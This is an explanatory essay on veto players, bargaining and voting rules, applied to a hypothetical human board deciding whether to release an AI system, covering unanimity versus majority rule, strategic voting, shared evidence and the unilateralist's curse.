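In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis asked how easily a political system can change its policies when several people or bodies must agree. Suppose three veto players have ideal points of 3, 5 and 8 on a policy scale from 0 to 10. They cannot change a status quo anywhere from 3 to 8, because any move left takes policy further from the player at 8 and any move right takes it further from the player at 3.

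A status quo of 1 is easier to change. The player at 3 prefers anything between 1 and 5, the player at 5 prefers anything between 1 and 9, and the player at 8 prefers everything above 1. The winset, the set of proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo, contains the points between 1 and 5. A fourth veto player at 2 would shrink the winset to the points between 1 and 3. The policies that nobody can change would then run from 2 to 8.

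Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because any change then needs one more player's agreement. Adding a player at 6 would make no difference, since any change that suits the players at both 5 and 8 also suits someone between them. Twenty veto players with ideal points between 3 and 8 therefore cause no more deadlock than two players at 3 and 8, so the number of signatures on an approval form is a poor guide to how often the process will stall.

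The distance between the outermost players matters more. Greater distance widens the range of policies that can't be changed, but it doesn't make every change harder. If the player at 8 moved to 10, that range would grow to 3–10. A status quo of 1 could still be replaced by any point between 1 and 5, because the player at 3 sets that limit.

A small winset also gives the agenda setter fewer options. With a status quo of 1 and the original three players, an agenda setter who wants the highest possible number can get almost 5. After the player at 2 joins, the same agenda setter can get at most 3.

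The example board fits on a line as well, if the options run from the most closed to the most open: N, D, T, A, F. Each member has a favourite, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Safety and Security have their favourite at T, Legal at A and Product at F. The theory therefore implies that under unanimity the board can move away from N or D but cannot leave T, A or F once one of them is in force. The full rankings give the same answer:

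| Status quo | What can pass under unanimity | What can pass with three votes of four |
|---|---|---|
| N: no release | A, T, D | A, T, D |
| D: delay for tests | T | A, T |
| T: trusted partners | nothing | nothing |
| A: release with safeguards | nothing | nothing |
| F: full release | nothing | A, T, D |

The two rules allow the same options when the committee starts from N. They differ most after a full release, when Product can keep the model in service against the wishes of the other three. Legal's veto never affects what can pass, because the other members already block everything he would. Under unanimity, he matters only when he makes the offer.

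The row for D shows that a vote to delay may also limit what can pass later. While N is the status quo, Safety would accept A. Once the board has agreed on more tests, Safety would rather continue them than accept A, so only T can pass. A Product member who expects to make the next offer might therefore vote against a delay to keep A possible, even though Product prefers D to N.

### Bargaining over something divisible

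Committee members may also bargain over something they can split, such as a budget, staff or computing time, which puts a single veto player in an extremely strong position. In Eyal Winter's 1996 model, members without a veto get nothing if no one loses anything by waiting. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, describes the broader pattern that the veto player's share falls as members lose more by waiting.

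Suppose a committee of three must divide a sum, and passing a division takes two votes, including the veto player's. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks to a fraction δ of its size and the committee tries again. The veto player needs only one of the other two members and can choose whichever will accept the smaller share, while those two cannot pass anything without the veto player.

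Let V be the share that the veto player expects before a round starts, and W the share that each of the others expects. A member accepts an offer if it is worth at least what she expects from the next round, which is δV or δW. The veto player proposes one time in three and keeps 1 − δW. The other two times, the proposer offers the veto player δV. So:

V = ⅓(1 − δW) + ⅔δV

The three expected shares add up to one, so W = (1 − V)/2. Solving for V gives:

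V = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ)

When δ is close to 1, so that members lose almost nothing by waiting, V is also close to 1. The other members can't pressure the veto player by threatening to wait, because the veto player can wait just as long and will have a partner whenever the talks resume.

| Predicted share of the sum | Sum shrinks by 50% | Sum shrinks by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player's expected share | 43% | 84% |
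| What the veto player keeps when proposing | 86% | 92% |
| What another proposer offers the veto player | 21% | 80% |
| What the veto player offers a partner | 14% | 8% |

A deadline protects the other members from the veto player if it is close and if they may get to make the last offer. Suppose that the sum stays the same size until a known final round and disappears if the committee hasn't agreed by then. In that round, the proposer can take everything, because even the veto player gets nothing by refusing. Each member has an equal chance of being that proposer and so expects a third of the sum. The veto player expects 44% when one more round can follow, 54% when two can, and 89% when ten can. In general, the veto player expects 1 − ⅔(⅚)ᵏ of the sum when k more rounds can follow.

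#### What happened in the laboratory

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested this theory with laboratory committees. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) describes the design. After a failed proposal, the money shrank by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in "non-urgent" ones. Control groups bargained without a veto player.

Committees with a veto player took longer to agree, and proposals from veto players won less consensus than those from other members. The theory makes no prediction about either. In the calculation above, the first proposal always passes because everyone knows what everyone else will accept. Real participants had to find this out as they bargained, and the money available shrank in the meantime.

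Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players, and they accepted smaller shares. Members of the control groups fell in between on both measures. Most coalition partners demanded more than the theory predicted they would accept, except for veto players in non-urgent committees, whose predicted share was already very large. Members without a veto also favoured one another when they voted and made proposals, but this did not increase their final shares.

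Sung found that veto players became excessively powerful when they could also make proposals, and suggested limiting their right to propose, for example by restricting their ability to chair committees. A committee can limit that right without changing anyone's veto.

### When today's deal is tomorrow's status quo

In Winter's model, bargaining ends when the members agree. But many committees keep meeting, and each agreement stays in force until they replace it. A release board, for example, might treat the safeguards it agreed on for one AI model as the starting point for the next.

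Nunnari studied a committee of three that divides a fixed sum in every period. A randomly chosen member proposes a new division, which needs the votes of the veto player and one other member to pass. If it fails, the previous division applies again. Members weight the future by a factor δ, so a higher δ means they are more patient.

Suppose that the veto player and one partner currently have 50 each and the third member has nothing. When the veto player proposes, the third member is the cheapest ally. She won't vote yes for nothing, because a richer veto player will be harder to bargain with later. Her price is the partner's current share multiplied by

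δ/(3 − 2δ)

With δ = 0.75, this factor is one half. The veto player gives her 25, takes 75 and leaves the old partner with nothing. At the veto player's next turn to propose, the member who now has nothing asks for 12.5, and the veto player's share rises to 87.5. With δ = 0.5, the factor is one quarter, and the same two proposals raise the veto player's share to almost 97. When the other members propose, they cannot cut the veto player's share, so they take from each other's shares instead.

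A patient veto player may accept a loss at first. Starting from an equal three-way split, with a discount factor of δ = 0.75, the veto player will accept a cut in its share from 33 to 17 if this leaves one of the other members with nothing, because that member will later support the veto player in return for a small share.

In this equilibrium, the veto player eventually gets nearly everything, no matter how patient the members are. If the veto player proposes less often, the process slows but doesn't stop. If they can never propose, their share stays at its starting level forever, because the power to block only protects what they already have.

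The prediction that the veto player captures nearly everything is less certain when members are very patient. Nunnari shows that other equilibria then exist, in which everyone keeps a share. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (2025) finds that having either veto power or more frequent chances to propose may make the other less valuable. This dispute does not affect the result about a veto player who never proposes, because that player has no proposal power.

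#### Testing the ratchet

Nunnari tested the model on 96 undergraduates in San Diego between November 2012 and February 2013. They formed three-person committees, each with one veto holder, and divided 60 units, worth two dollars, in each round. The computer drew the starting division at random. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, and a higher chance of continuing represented greater patience.

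| | Less patient | More patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round | 50% | 75% |
| Committees | 320 | 160 |
| Outcomes that gave the veto player at least two-thirds | 43% | 36% |
| Outcomes that gave every member at least a quarter | 15% | 23% |
| Chance that such a near-equal split survived the next round | 55% | 80% |

The ratchet appeared in both groups. The veto player's average share rose gradually, and more slowly in the more patient committees. Once a veto player had two-thirds or more, the committee left that situation only 2% or 3% of the time. Proposers usually took from one member and shared the gain with another, as the theory predicts.

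Near-equal splits usually lasted in the experiment, especially in patient committees. This was the clearest departure from the theory, which predicts that a committee will abandon such a split at once because any proposer can do better by leaving one member out. Members without a veto also had to offer the veto player more than predicted to win its vote. When their proposals passed, the veto player's share had risen by about 4 units in the more patient committees and 7 in the less patient ones, though in theory it should not rise at all.

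People in this experiment divided a fixed sum, as in the experiments on voting by veto, but members of a release board share some aims. Nunnari suggests extending the work to committees whose members have partly aligned interests. The experiment is good evidence of how a veto player exploits a series of bargains, but weaker evidence of how much of this a real board would allow.

### Reasons to stall

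A member holds out when she blocks a proposal she prefers to the status quo in the hope of a better one. Holding out works best under unanimity, where the proposer can't replace her with a member who would accept less. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, analysed a committee whose members have different fallbacks, the amounts they receive if the talks collapse. Under unanimity, a member with a better fallback always gets a better deal. Under rules that require fewer votes, a good fallback can hurt her, because she demands more for her vote and the others may leave her out.

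Holding out causes costly delay even when a deal eventually follows. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* compared majority rule with unanimity in the laboratory and found that individual participants were more likely to reject an offer under unanimity. This added to the delay caused by needing more people to agree. The result supports Buchanan and Tullock's case for rules that require less than unanimity.

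Members can also bluff about what they would accept. Safety prefers A to N, but she could claim that she would rather shelve the model than release it to the public, even with safeguards. If Product believes her, it will expect A to fail and will offer T instead, which gives Safety her first choice rather than her third.

Product can test Safety's threat by making A a final offer. Safety must then accept A, her third choice, or veto it and get N, her fourth. If this is the board's last decision, she should accept. If she expects to review many more models, she may veto A so that people believe her next time. The board is then left with N, although all four members prefer A to N and none of them has misjudged the model.

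Fear of blame can lead a committee member to refuse a release even when she privately thinks that approving it is best for the company. Suppose that a release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. The company gains 100 if all goes well and loses 2,000 if it doesn't, so on average it gains 79. The member gets one unit of credit for approving a successful release, but 200 units of blame for approving a harmful one. On average, approval leaves her about one unit worse off than refusal. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a member's share of the blame for a bad release is larger than her share of the credit for a good one.

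Publicity can push her the other way. If everyone knows that she alone stopped a popular product, and nobody can see the harm she prevented, she may get more blame for refusing than for approving. Colleagues can exploit this. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty have studied a tactic in US politics in which Congress passes a bill it expects the president to veto so that voters will blame him. Product could likewise put F to a vote, knowing it will fail, so that the minutes show Safety and Security blocking it. A series of vetoes may then reflect political tactics rather than the danger of the proposals.

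### What ends a deadlock

Side payments can turn a blocked proposal into one that everybody accepts if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Suppose trusted partners already have the model, and Product wants to move from T to A. Product would gain 10 and Legal 4, while Safety would lose 5 and Security 2. The winners' total gain is 14, so they could compensate the losers with more than the 7 they lose and still come out ahead.

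But each loser has a reason to ask for more than they lose. If Safety demands 10 and Security demands 5, the total is 15 and the deal collapses, even though 7 would have been enough. Payments therefore work best when people can check how much each member really loses from a change, and when only a few members can hold out.

On a release board, Product might give Safety a larger travel budget in return for her vote. The model would be no safer than before, and the company would lose the benefit of her veto. If Product instead pays for more testers or stronger safeguards, these can reduce the risk that made her object, so her vote still reflects how safe she thinks the model is.

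Linking two issues can help break a deadlock when members care about them to different degrees. Suppose that two members have ideal points of 3 and 8 on each of two issues, and the status quo is 5.5 on both. One member would block any move on a single issue. But if the member at 3 cares three times as much about the first issue and the other member three times as much about the second, they can agree to move the first to 4.5 and the second to 6.5. Each gains three units on the issue they care about more and loses one on the other. However, once members get used to such trades, someone with no objection to a release may block it to win something unrelated.

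Deadlines help when members agree that something should happen but disagree about what. Product might hold out for A and Safety for T, although each prefers the other's option to N. If N becomes final on Friday, whoever makes the last offer before then will probably get their way. Ali and colleagues note that a short horizon gives the proposer considerable power, because other members can believe a threat not to return with a better offer.

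The default outcome when the deadline passes matters more than the date. If the model goes into further testing, Safety can refuse A and wait, so only T can pass. If the rules release the model automatically, Product can vote against every restriction and wait for a full release.

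## Does requiring everyone's consent prevent wrong approvals?

Board members who want the same thing can still disagree because they have seen different evidence. Suppose five reviewers all want to release an AI system if it is safe and stop it if it is dangerous. None has a product to sell or a reputation to protect, so the bargaining and blame described in the previous section do not arise.

The board can approve a dangerous system (a wrongful approval) or reject a safe one (a wrongful rejection). Suppose that half of the systems it sees are dangerous and that both mistakes are equally bad. Each reviewer runs her own test, which gives either a reassuring result or a warning. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the reviewers' errors are independent. For now, assume that every reviewer votes according to her test result.

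| Approvals needed | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Under unanimity, the board approves a dangerous system only if all five tests are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The probability that it approves a safe system is 0.8⁵, or just under a third, because all five tests must be right. Under majority rule, the board makes a mistake when at least three tests are wrong, which happens 5.8% of the time whether the system is safe or dangerous.

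On these figures, requiring everyone's consent prevents wrong approvals, but it also means rejecting two out of three safe systems. If a board saw 1,000 systems, it would release about 29 dangerous ones and stop 29 safe ones under majority rule. Under unanimity, it would probably release no dangerous ones and stop 336 safe ones.

### Chains of approval

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose between projects. They compared a hierarchy, where two people must approve a project in turn, with what they called a polyarchy, where either person can approve it alone. If each person accepts a good project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The same formulas apply to bad projects, with a lower p.

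With tests that are right 80% of the time, two reviewers in a hierarchy, where both must approve, accept 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. In a polyarchy, where either can approve, they accept 96% and 36%. The polyarchy accepts 32 percentage points more of each kind, so it does better only if the extra good projects gain more than the extra bad ones lose. Requiring a second approval therefore hurts a firm more when most of its proposals are sound than when most are poor.

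A chain of five approvals is a unanimity rule with the reviews done one after another. It leads to the same mistakes as five simultaneous votes if each reviewer follows her own test, but it takes less work because the first refusal ends the review. In the example, a dangerous system gets 1.2 reviews on average and a safe one 3.4. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be, and how much consensus it should require, when evaluation is costly.

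Their 1985 formulas treat each reviewer's chance of accepting a project as fixed. A reviewer who knows that four colleagues must also sign might behave differently from one who decides alone.

### Why a reviewer with a warning might approve

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) worked out what happens when she does, using juries that can convict only if every juror votes to convict. On a release board, approval corresponds to conviction, and a dangerous system corresponds to an innocent defendant.

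The argument depends on when a vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result given how the others vote. Under unanimity, a reviewer's vote is pivotal only if the other four all approve. If any of them refuses, the system stays unreleased whatever she does. She can therefore decide how to vote by supposing that the other four have approved, and their approval is evidence about the system.

Suppose her own test gave a warning and the others vote as their tests suggest. Her vote matters only if the other four all approve, which means their tests were all reassuring. The odds that the system is safe start at 1 to 1. Each reassuring result multiplies them by 4, because it is four times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one (80% against 20%), and a warning divides them by 4. Four reassuring results and one warning give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance that the system is safe,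 so she should approve it despite the warning.

But the others can reason in the same way. If all five approved every system, she would learn nothing from the other four approvals. Based on her own warning alone, the odds would be 1 to 4, and she should refuse.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Let s be the probability that a reviewer with a warning approves anyway. Reviewers with a reassuring result always approve. Each reviewer then approves a safe system with probability 0.8 + 0.2s and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. For a reviewer with a warning to be willing to vote either way, four approvals must raise the odds by exactly as much as her warning lowers them:

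((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 4

The fourth root of 4 is √2, so

0.8 + 0.2s = √2 × (0.2 + 0.8s)

which gives s ≈ 0.555. A reviewer with a warning approves about 55.5% of the time. Each reviewer then approves a safe system with probability 0.911 and a dangerous one with probability 0.644. Raising both to the fifth power gives the board's decisions:

| | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
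|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity, everyone follows her test | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic reviewers | 11.1% | 37.2% |

With strategic reviewers, unanimity does worse than majority rule on both counts, and 15% of the systems it approves are dangerous. Majority rule doesn't create the same temptation, because a vote is pivotal when the other four split two against two. Their results then cancel out, so a reviewer should follow her own test.

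The strategic reviewers approve systems despite some warnings because the unanimity rule rejects far too many safe ones. This isn't careless or dishonest, since it cuts the board's overall error rate from 33.6% to 24.2%. But they can only offset the rule by also letting through more of the dangerous systems.

#### Adding more reviewers

More reviewers make majority rule more accurate but do little for unanimity:

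| Reviewers | Majority: either mistake | Unanimity: dangerous approved | Unanimity: safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.1% | 37.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 14.8% | 37.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

As the group grows, each reviewer relies more on the others, and those who have seen a warning sign approve more often. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that, in their model, the chance of a mistake goes to zero in large groups under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

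In the row for three reviewers, unanimity still approves fewer dangerous systems than majority rule does, although it rejects far more safe ones. Strategic voting always weakens unanimity's protection against wrongful approvals, but unanimity approves more dangerous systems than majority rule only on larger boards.

### What the result depends on

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, reviewers vote without talking to each other, a refusal is final, and everyone knows how accurate everyone else's evidence is. Each reviewer also has to work out what the others' approval would imply, and expect them to do the same. Few people reason like this explicitly, but a reviewer who thinks "if something were badly wrong, one of the others would have caught it" has reached much the same conclusion.

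The calculation also assumes that the reviewers all behave alike, but there are other equilibria. In one, three of the five sign everything and two follow their tests. If both checkers approve, their two reassuring results outweigh a signer's warning, so the signers are right to approve anyway. A checker with a warning is indifferent, because the other checker's approval cancels it out, so she may as well refuse. This board approves 4% of dangerous systems and rejects 36% of safe ones, both lower than when all five reviewers sometimes sign despite a warning. A form with five signatures may therefore reflect only two real reviews, and the board may make fewer errors that way, as long as the two checkers know who they are.

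In a much worse equilibrium, all five refuse everything. No single reviewer can change the result by approving, so none has a reason to.

#### When a warning is close to proof

The kind of evidence matters even more than the number of reviewers. In the example, a warning and a reassuring result are equally strong, so one cancels the other. But suppose reviewers are searching for a fatal flaw, and each has a 20% chance of finding one in a dangerous system and no chance in a safe one. Finding a flaw then proves that the system is dangerous, while finding nothing is only weak evidence that it is safe.

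A reviewer who has found the flaw always refuses, because no number of approvals from colleagues should persuade her. Under unanimity, the board approves a dangerous system only if all five reviewers miss the flaw, so it approves 32.8% of dangerous systems and rejects no safe ones. Under majority rule, at least three of the five would have to find the flaw to stop the release, so the board would approve 94.2% of dangerous systems.

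This result holds even if reviewers occasionally raise false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly reports a flaw in 1% of safe systems, requiring unanimity rejects 4.9% of safe systems and still stops about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who reports a flaw should still refuse consent after hearing that four colleagues found nothing, because the system is then only about 10% likely to be safe.

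So unanimity works well when reviewers look for decisive flaws and badly when they each form a general impression. A security tester who has reproduced a break-in has found something close to proof, but the rule treats that refusal the same as one from a colleague who thinks the test scores look slightly worrying.

### Talking before the vote

Real boards usually discuss a system before they vote on it. If all five reviewers honestly report their results, they share all the available evidence and do best by following the majority of the results. They then approve an unsafe system 5.8% of the time and reject a safe one equally often, even if the rule requires unanimity. When three results are reassuring and two are warnings, the odds are 4 to 1 that the system is safe, so all five reviewers approve and the minutes record a unanimous vote despite the split evidence.

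Reviewers who share a goal have no reason to lie about their results. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* makes this point as one of its replies to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. It adds two features of real trials to their model: jurors can communicate, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal.

If a split vote leads to a new review, as in a mistrial, one reviewer's refusal no longer settles the matter. Suppose the five reviewers must be unanimous either to approve or to reject, and a split sends the system to five new reviewers with new tests. A reviewer whose test gives a warning, and who supposes that the other four approve, would be right 98.5% of the time if she joined them. If she refuses, new reviewers take over, and the eventual decision is right 99.9% of the time when everyone follows her own test. She should therefore refuse, and unanimity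 works as its defenders hope. Decisions take longer, however, requiring three boards on average. Each board also needs new evidence, because reviewers who only reread the old test reports will probably split in the same way or repeat the same mistake.

Voting in turn does not replace discussion. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that the predictions for unanimity also hold when members vote one after another. If the first two of five reviewers approve, the third reviewer's vote still matters only if the last two approve as well. She therefore assumes that all four others approve, as she would in a secret ballot.

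#### When members may not want quite the same thing

Honest discussion is harder when members weigh the evidence differently. Suppose that five reviewers each have one result. Four of them want at least three reassuring results before a release, while the fifth would accept two. Her own result is a warning. Her report affects the decision only if the others have two reassuring results and two warnings. In that case she wants the release, but it will go ahead only if she reports her result as reassuring. She therefore has a reason to play down the warning.

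David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen (2006) found in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that unanimity allows everyone to share everything they know only if all members know that they would always agree once they had the same evidence. Whenever full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other voting rule, but majority rule can support it even when members are unsure of each other's preferences.

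Unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought", Feddersen told Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote*, although it is often defended as a way to force a group to listen to its doubters. A member who can stop a release alone has less need to persuade anybody, and colleagues who fear her veto have a reason to keep evidence that raises doubts from her.

In *Deliberative Voting*, Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv (2007) concluded instead that when members can talk freely before voting, every rule from two votes up to one short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This is because members can all vote for whatever they agreed on in discussion, and no single member can change the result by voting the other way. Under unanimity, one member can change the result, so some agreements that would hold under a weaker rule do not. The theorem covers only which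 outcomes are possible, so two boards with different rules could still develop different habits.

The case for unanimity is stronger when discussion takes time, because a board that needs only three votes may stop talking once three members are satisfied. Stopping early does no harm if all five members have equally strong results, since the last two could not change the decision, but it does harm if the fourth member has found a fatal flaw and nobody asks her.

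### What people did in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six. The experimenters secretly chose one of two jars, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Seven of the ten balls were red in one jar and blue in the other. Each participant saw the colour of one ball, which pointed to the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted on which jar had been chosen. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed unanimity to convict. Some held a straw poll before the real vote.

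Under unanimity without a straw poll, participants often voted to convict when their own ball pointed to innocence:

| | Groups of three | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of such votes | 31% | 65% |
| Observed share | 36% | 48% |
| Wrongful convictions at the predicted share | 14% | 19% |
| Wrongful convictions at the observed share | 17% | 7% |

The last two rows are calculations, not counts of what the groups did. They assume that members vote independently and always convict when their ball points to guilt. People in the larger groups voted against their own evidence more often than people in the smaller ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than predicted. When six votes have to coincide, that shortfall is enough to reverse the result. Larger groups would convict more innocent defendants than smaller ones at the predicted rate, but fewer at the observed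 rate.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. They explain both the individual votes and the group decisions by assuming that people sometimes vote the wrong way by mistake, but do so less often when they have more to lose. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction.

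This gives the simple view of unanimity some support. The rule protected the innocent in these groups even though many members voted strategically, but it was bad at convicting the guilty. At the observed rate, groups of six would acquit 64% of guilty defendants, compared with 48% at the predicted rate.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv also asked groups to identify a jar after each member had seen one ball from it. The groups had nine members and decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members' interests were the same in some groups and conflicted in others. Some groups voted without communicating, while others could first exchange any messages they liked by computer.

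The theory predicts how often nine people will make mistakes when they share a goal, consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, and each have evidence that is right 70% of the time. If they vote under a unanimity rule without communicating, they should make one kind of mistake 20% of the time and the other 48%. If they pool their evidence, they should make each kind about 10% of the time under any voting rule.

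Goeree and Yariv found that the voting rule made a significant difference to the results when participants could not communicate. When they could, the differences between the three rules shrank considerably, and groups made better decisions under all of them. Participants mostly sent their messages to the whole group and revealed what they had seen, and the messages predicted the group's decision well.

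Participants in the experiments, however, could report the colour of a ball in one word and had no reason to be embarrassed by it. A reviewer may need an hour to explain why a test result worries her, and her manager may be in the room. The experiments show that discussion can largely remove the difference between voting rules when evidence is easy to share, but they are weaker evidence about boards where sharing it is hard.

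### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a member may vote no because their evidence points slightly against the proposal or because they think it must not happen, and the rule treats both votes as vetoes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get rid of unanimity rule*, propose separating the two by letting each member vote for the proposal, vote against it or veto it. Any veto blocks the proposal, and if nobody uses one, the majority decides.

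Majority rule with veto power is provably Pareto superior to commonly used unanimous rules, meaning that some members do better under it and none does worse. In a broad class of situations, it is also efficient before members learn their evidence, meaning that no other rule could improve one member's prospects without harming another's. Any member determined to stop a proposal can still veto it, so the rule remains unanimous in an important sense.

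When five reviewers have equally strong tests, the new rule gives the same results as majority rule, and each kind of mistake has a 5.8% chance of happening. A reviewer whose test gives a warning votes against the release but has no reason to veto it. A veto would change the result only if at least three of the other reviewers approved, and in that case the reassuring test results outnumber the warnings.

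The veto becomes useful when some evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose each reviewer runs her usual test and, if the system is dangerous, also has an independent 20% chance of finding proof of a fatal flaw. Reviewers who find proof vote against the release under majority rule and veto it under the combined rule. The others follow their tests.

| | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
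|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Majority rule with a veto | 1.9% | 5.8% |

The veto stops some dangerous systems that a majority would have released, and it blocks no safe ones because reviewers use it only when they have proof of danger. If they began to veto whenever their tests gave a warning, the rule would work like unanimity and wrongly reject just as many safe systems. Reviewers who share a goal have no reason to do this, but a reviewer might if she expects more blame for releasing a dangerous system than for rejecting a safe one. The rule provides no way to distinguish her veto from one based on proof.

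Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe also tested their idea in laboratory experiments, which they describe in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015). They compared unanimity with and without "constructive abstention", which, like an abstention under the EU's unanimity rule, does not block a proposal. They report strong support for the version with abstention and recommend it to real institutions because it is simple.

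Reviewers can express mild doubt by abstaining only if abstentions affect the decision. Suppose reviewers who see a warning abstain, and a release needs no minimum number of votes in favour. One reassuring result out of five would then be enough for approval, and the board would release two-thirds of the dangerous systems. Requiring three votes in favour would prevent this and still let any reviewer veto a release.

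### When reviewers rely on the same evidence

All of these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same test report, they will make the same errors, and the board will make each kind of mistake 20% of the time, whether approval requires one vote or all five.

Most boards fall somewhere between relying on a single result and having an independent result for each member. Suppose that all five members of a board rely on the same result half the time and on independent results the other half, and that they always vote as the evidence suggests.

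| | Independent evidence | Shared evidence half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: dangerous approved | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Majority: safe rejected | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Unanimity: dangerous approved | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| Unanimity: safe rejected | 67.2% | 43.6% |

Shared evidence roughly doubles the mistakes under majority rule, but it makes wrongful approvals under unanimity about 300 times as common. Unanimity protects against wrongful approvals because five people are unlikely to all be wrong at once, but this becomes much more likely when they can all be wrong for the same reason. The board then loses most of that protection, while unanimity still rejects over 40% of safe systems.

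Shared evidence also changes what a reviewer should infer from her colleagues' approval. Suppose she ran her own test and got a warning, while the other four all read the same reassuring report. Their approvals count as one finding, which her warning cancels, so the system is 50% likely to be safe. If she counted them as four separate findings, she would wrongly put the chance at 98.5%. Before she defers to the others, she needs to know whether they relied on the same evidence.

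A sixth reviewer adds almost nothing under any voting rule by reading the same report as the other five, but may add a good deal by running a different kind of test.

### When any one person can act

The first row of the first table describes a group in which one approval is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study such a group in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each member can take a step that affects everyone, and all of them care only about the common good. The paper shows that if each member acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

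Suppose five developers each hold a copy of the same dangerous system, and any of them can publish it. Each has a test that is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks the system is safe is 67.2%, and with ten developers it is 89%. The risk rises even if no developer becomes more reckless, because the most optimistic one decides whether the system is published.

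Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares that curse to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Someone who finds that she alone wants to act is in a similar position.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. They consider several ways to apply it. The group can discuss the matter and pool its evidence. Each person can consider what the others' restraint implies, or defer to the group despite privately disagreeing.

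Developers can apply the reasoning of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors in reverse. A developer's decision matters only if the other four hold back, and their restraint is evidence of danger. In the corresponding equilibrium, a developer with a reassuring result holds back 55.5% of the time. Somebody then publishes 37.2% of dangerous systems instead of 67.2%, while 11.1% of safe systems stay unpublished. This reasoning reduces the curse, but pooling the evidence would lower both error rates to 5.8%.

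A board that requires unanimity to escape the unilateralist's curse creates the opposite problem. Because any one member can block a deployment, the most pessimistic member decides, and two-thirds of safe systems are never released.

The two problems differ in how easily someone can correct them. Once one developer publishes a system, the others cannot take it back, whereas a board can review a blocked system again. Repeat reviews give safe systems another chance at approval, but they do the same for dangerous ones. If strategic reviewers used the same voting strategy each time, with fresh evidence, a dangerous system would have an 11.1% chance of approval at its first review and a 30% chance of approval within three.

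People disagree about how seriously to take the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many people who acted against the prevailing view turned out to be right, and a rule of conformity would have stopped them. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general habit, but it carries less weight for steps whose harm would be severe and permanent, because a good record on smaller risks tells us little about such steps.

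The curse also limits what any one company's board can achieve. Suppose five companies each have an equally dangerous system and a five-member board that decides by majority vote on its own independent evidence. Each board has a 5.8% chance of wrongly approving its system, so the chance that at least one does is 26%. That chance would rise to 44% if all five boards required unanimity and their members voted strategically.

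## How often do institutions with vetoes stall?

Institutions that give each member a veto differ widely in how often they stall. The member states of the European Union regularly pass measures by unanimity, though slowly. In eighteenth-century Poland, where any deputy could end a session of parliament, only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of King Augustus III.

Decision times and changes to proposals are better evidence of stalling than the number of vetoes, because people tend to drop or rewrite proposals they expect someone to block.

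### How much slower is unanimity in the EU?

The treaty article behind a proposal determines whether the EU's Council needs unanimity or a qualified majority to adopt it, so researchers can compare how long proposals take under each rule. They measure the time from the proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to its adoption by the Council. Some proposals are still pending when a study ends, and these are often the ones in the most trouble. Event history analysis keeps them in the data as cases that lasted at least until the study ended.

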